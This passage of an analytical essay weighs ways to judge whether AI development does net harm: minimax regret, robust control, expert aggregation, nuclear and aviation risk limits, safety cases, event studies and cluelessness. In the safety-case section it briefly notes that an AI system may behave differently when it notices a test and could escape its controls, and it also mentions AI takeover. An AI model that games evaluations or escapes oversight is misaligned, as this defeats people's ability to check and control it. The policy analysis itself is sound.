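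One method, minimax regret, doesn't use probabilities. A choice's regret in a given situation is how much worse its result is than the best result available. The planner picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example at the start of this section, suppose people can also run a perfect test that lowers the result by 0.1.

| Choice | Value if the risk is 1% | Value if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
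|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.8 | −3 | 3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Test, then decide | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Testing is clearly best, and refusing is better than going ahead if no test is available. Nobody had to agree on how likely the 20% risk was to reach this ranking. But the method is very sensitive to which situations people put on the list. Suppose the list also included a situation in which civilisation will probably collapse without AI, so that refusing is worth −5 while going ahead is still worth 0.8. The largest regret from refusing would rise to 5.8, and going ahead would become the minimax regret choice when no test is available, even if almost nobody believed the new situation was real. Anyone who uses minimax regret to reach a verdict should therefore have to defend their choice of situations.

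A planner can instead keep a best estimate but allow for its being wrong. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's version values a choice at

−λ × ln(E[e^(−u/λ)])

where u is the value of each outcome and λ is how much the planner trusts the estimate. A small λ gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With the 4.8% average risk, going ahead is worth 0.04 if trust is complete, and still about 0.03 if λ is 1,000. If λ is 100 the value falls to −0.06, and if it is 20 it falls to −0.59, because the planner acts as though the risk were 12%. A modest amount of distrust is enough to reverse a verdict so close to break-even, but no experiment can tell a government what λ should be.

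The choice becomes harder when several experts have their own models. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) uses disagreement about the future of AI as an opening example. Its planner wants to maximise everyone's welfare but fears that each person's beliefs may be distorted. Under the paper's main assumptions, the planner always adopts one person's beliefs instead of averaging them, because the planner sees an average as a statistical artefact. For example, if one expert's theory implies a 1% risk and another's implies 20%, neither theory supports the average of 10.5%.

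Mudekereza also finds that averaging is possible again when people have different values, some of them share at least one belief, and each person's set of plausible beliefs has a regular shape around a central one. The planner then uses a weighted average of the central beliefs, giving more weight to people with smaller sets, who are more confident. That may be a poor rule for AI, where the most confident people disagree with each other most. For a government, an average of expert opinion isn't automatically a neutral or cautious choice. With the two experts above and a 5% break-even risk, a planner would go ahead if they followed the first expert, but would refuse if they followed the second or the average.

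These methods can justify caution but not confidence that development is harmful. A planner who refuses because she distrusts a 4.8% estimate still doesn't know whether the true risk is higher or lower.

### Making the developer prove it

Engineers in dangerous industries often work to a risk limit instead of trying to decide whether their technology is good for the world. A regulator sets the limit, and the operator has to show that the risk is within it. In aviation, a failure that would cause a crash with many deaths must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as roughly one in a billion per hour of flight. For nuclear power, the American regulator's goal is for a reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage.

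The plant's operator argues for its safety in a safety case, which links each claim to evidence. If the case isn't convincing, permission is refused. The burden of proof is therefore on the operator, so critics don't have to show that the plant is dangerous, and nobody has to predict all of its benefits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that nobody should face more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death from a risk that others impose on them for the good of society. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 1 in 2,600 a year, roughly four times the limit. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within it. Whether the risk exceeds the limit therefore depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

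That limit covers the risk to one person, and most people think a single disaster that kills many is worse. The same regulator treats an industrial accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Many safety rules lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, that would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, and no developer could show that its risk was that low. Governments would have to set a limit specifically for extinction rather than adapt one meant for industrial accidents.

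Proving that a system meets even the looser limit would be difficult. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000 per trial, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a disaster. Aircraft designers avoid running so many trials by testing parts separately and calculating how likely they are to fail together. An AI system has no such parts, and it may behave differently when it notices a test.

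Developers would therefore have to rely on other arguments. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four:

- the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe;
- it could cause one, but the controls around it are strong enough to prevent that;
- it could escape the controls, but it can be trusted not to;
- other AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

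Developers can defend weak systems most easily. As AI improves, they will have to rely on arguments further down the list, which are much harder to check.

Safety cases also fail when the people writing them assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case, finished the year before, had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Calculated limits can also be optimistic. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate the American goal allows, although many of the reactors were older designs not built to meet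 it.

Considering only a technology's risks can also do harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that replacing nuclear power mainly with fossil fuels led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Bostrom would say the same of a limit on AI that delayed medical progress. A failed safety case means that a developer has not proved its system safe. That is a good reason to withhold permission when the possible harm is extinction, but it isn't evidence that the system would do more harm than good.

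### A verdict on one developer

Judging one company also requires a stated alternative, because closing down would give its rivals a different opportunity from a six-month pause. It then requires a prediction of how rivals would respond, written down before they do. An independent panel could estimate the chance that a named rival starts a larger training run by June if the company pauses in March, and the chance if it doesn't. Suppose the panel says 60% and 50%. Only one of these estimates can be checked against what happens, because the company will either pause or not. But if the panel's forecasts were consistently accurate over many such decisions, that would justify some trust in its estimate of the difference.

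A company willing to hold back a model for a month in the next year could learn more by choosing the month at random. No accident or new discovery would then have prompted the delay, so any difference in rivals' behaviour that month would be due to the delay or to chance. One such delay would show very little, but several companies doing this for a few years might produce useful evidence. Short delays would still not show how rivals would react if a company left the field for good.

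Economists use event studies to measure how an announcement affects a company's value. They estimate how much its shares would normally have moved that day, given the market, and compare that with how much they did move. If one developer announces a pause and a rival's shares rise by 3% instead of the expected 1%, investors seem to think the pause makes the rival 2% more valuable, or $40 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. Investors might be right that the rival will win customers, but the share price doesn't show whether it will test its models less carefully.

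The same approach would be more informative with data on safety itself. For example, suppose that after a pause, rivals' average testing time for new models fell from 40 days to 30, while developers in a different market went from 40 days to 36 over the same period. The pause may then have cut rivals' testing by about six days, since it would probably have fallen by four days anyway. Evaluators with access to several companies could collect such figures. They would also need to estimate how much six fewer days of testing affect the risk of catastrophe, which no event study can measure.

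### If nobody can foresee the long run

Some philosophers think such verdicts can never be justified, because most of an action's effects are too far in the future to predict. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. If nobody can foresee even the effects of sparing one person, it seems absurd to claim to know whether transformative AI will be good for the world over thousands of years.

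Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many unforeseeable effects are no problem. Helping someone across the road might lead to a tyrant's birth, but so might not helping, and there is no reason to think either is more likely, so these effects cancel out in expectation. She thinks the problem is harder when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. AI development is such a case, because slowing it could give people time to build better institutions or give a dictatorship time to catch up, and either would matter for centuries.

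Suppose we know that development will do 2 units of harm over the next century, and that its later effects are equally likely to be worth anything from −100 to +100. The expected value is −2, which counts against development, but the chance that it does more harm than good overall is only 51%. If the later effects ranged from −90 to +100 instead, the expected value would be +3. We could never tell which range was correct. If we give the whole future equal weight, we may be unable to be confident in either conclusion.

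Human extinction is a partial exception, since it is easy to predict that there would be no people in the distant future. Whether that is a great loss depends on how good the human future would have been, and on whether AI systems left behind would have lives of value, as Barnett's argument assumes. But someone who thinks the human future is likely to be good can want to prevent extinction without predicting that future in detail.

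The objection applies equally to people who are confident that AI will be good for the world and to anyone who thinks doing nothing is safe, so it gives no reason to go ahead by default. It is also weak against the person-affecting view, which requires forecasts only for the lifetimes of people alive now, though these could be very long if Bostrom's hopes for medicine come true. Those who accept the objection might still prefer choices that later generations can reverse. That preference assumes that later generations will know more than we do and use their knowledge well.

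### A checklist for either verdict

Someone who claims that AI development does more harm than good, or more good than harm, should be able to answer the same questions:

- What is the alternative, and could anyone bring it about?
- Whose interests count, over what period, and does the verdict change if other people's interests count too?
- What is the break-even risk, and how much of the credible range of risk lies on the wrong side of it?
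- Does the risk estimate cover every serious route to catastrophe, and does it allow for steps that share a cause?
- Would another reasonable way of combining the experts reverse the result?
- What discovery would change the verdict, how soon could people make it, and what would it cost to wait?
- Who checked the argument without having money or a reputation at stake?
- If the claim is about one developer, what will its rivals do in each case, and who wrote that down beforehand?

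Growiec and Prettner's case against transformative AI is strong on the first question, because they compare an AI takeover with a clearly described alternative. It is weak on the third, because their 0.28% threshold depends on an unusually high value of life. Jones's value implies a threshold of roughly 16%, and many credible risk estimates lie between the two. Amodei also names the alternative when he claims that Anthropic lowers the overall risk, but he has a stake in the answer and has not published a prediction of what rivals would do without the company.
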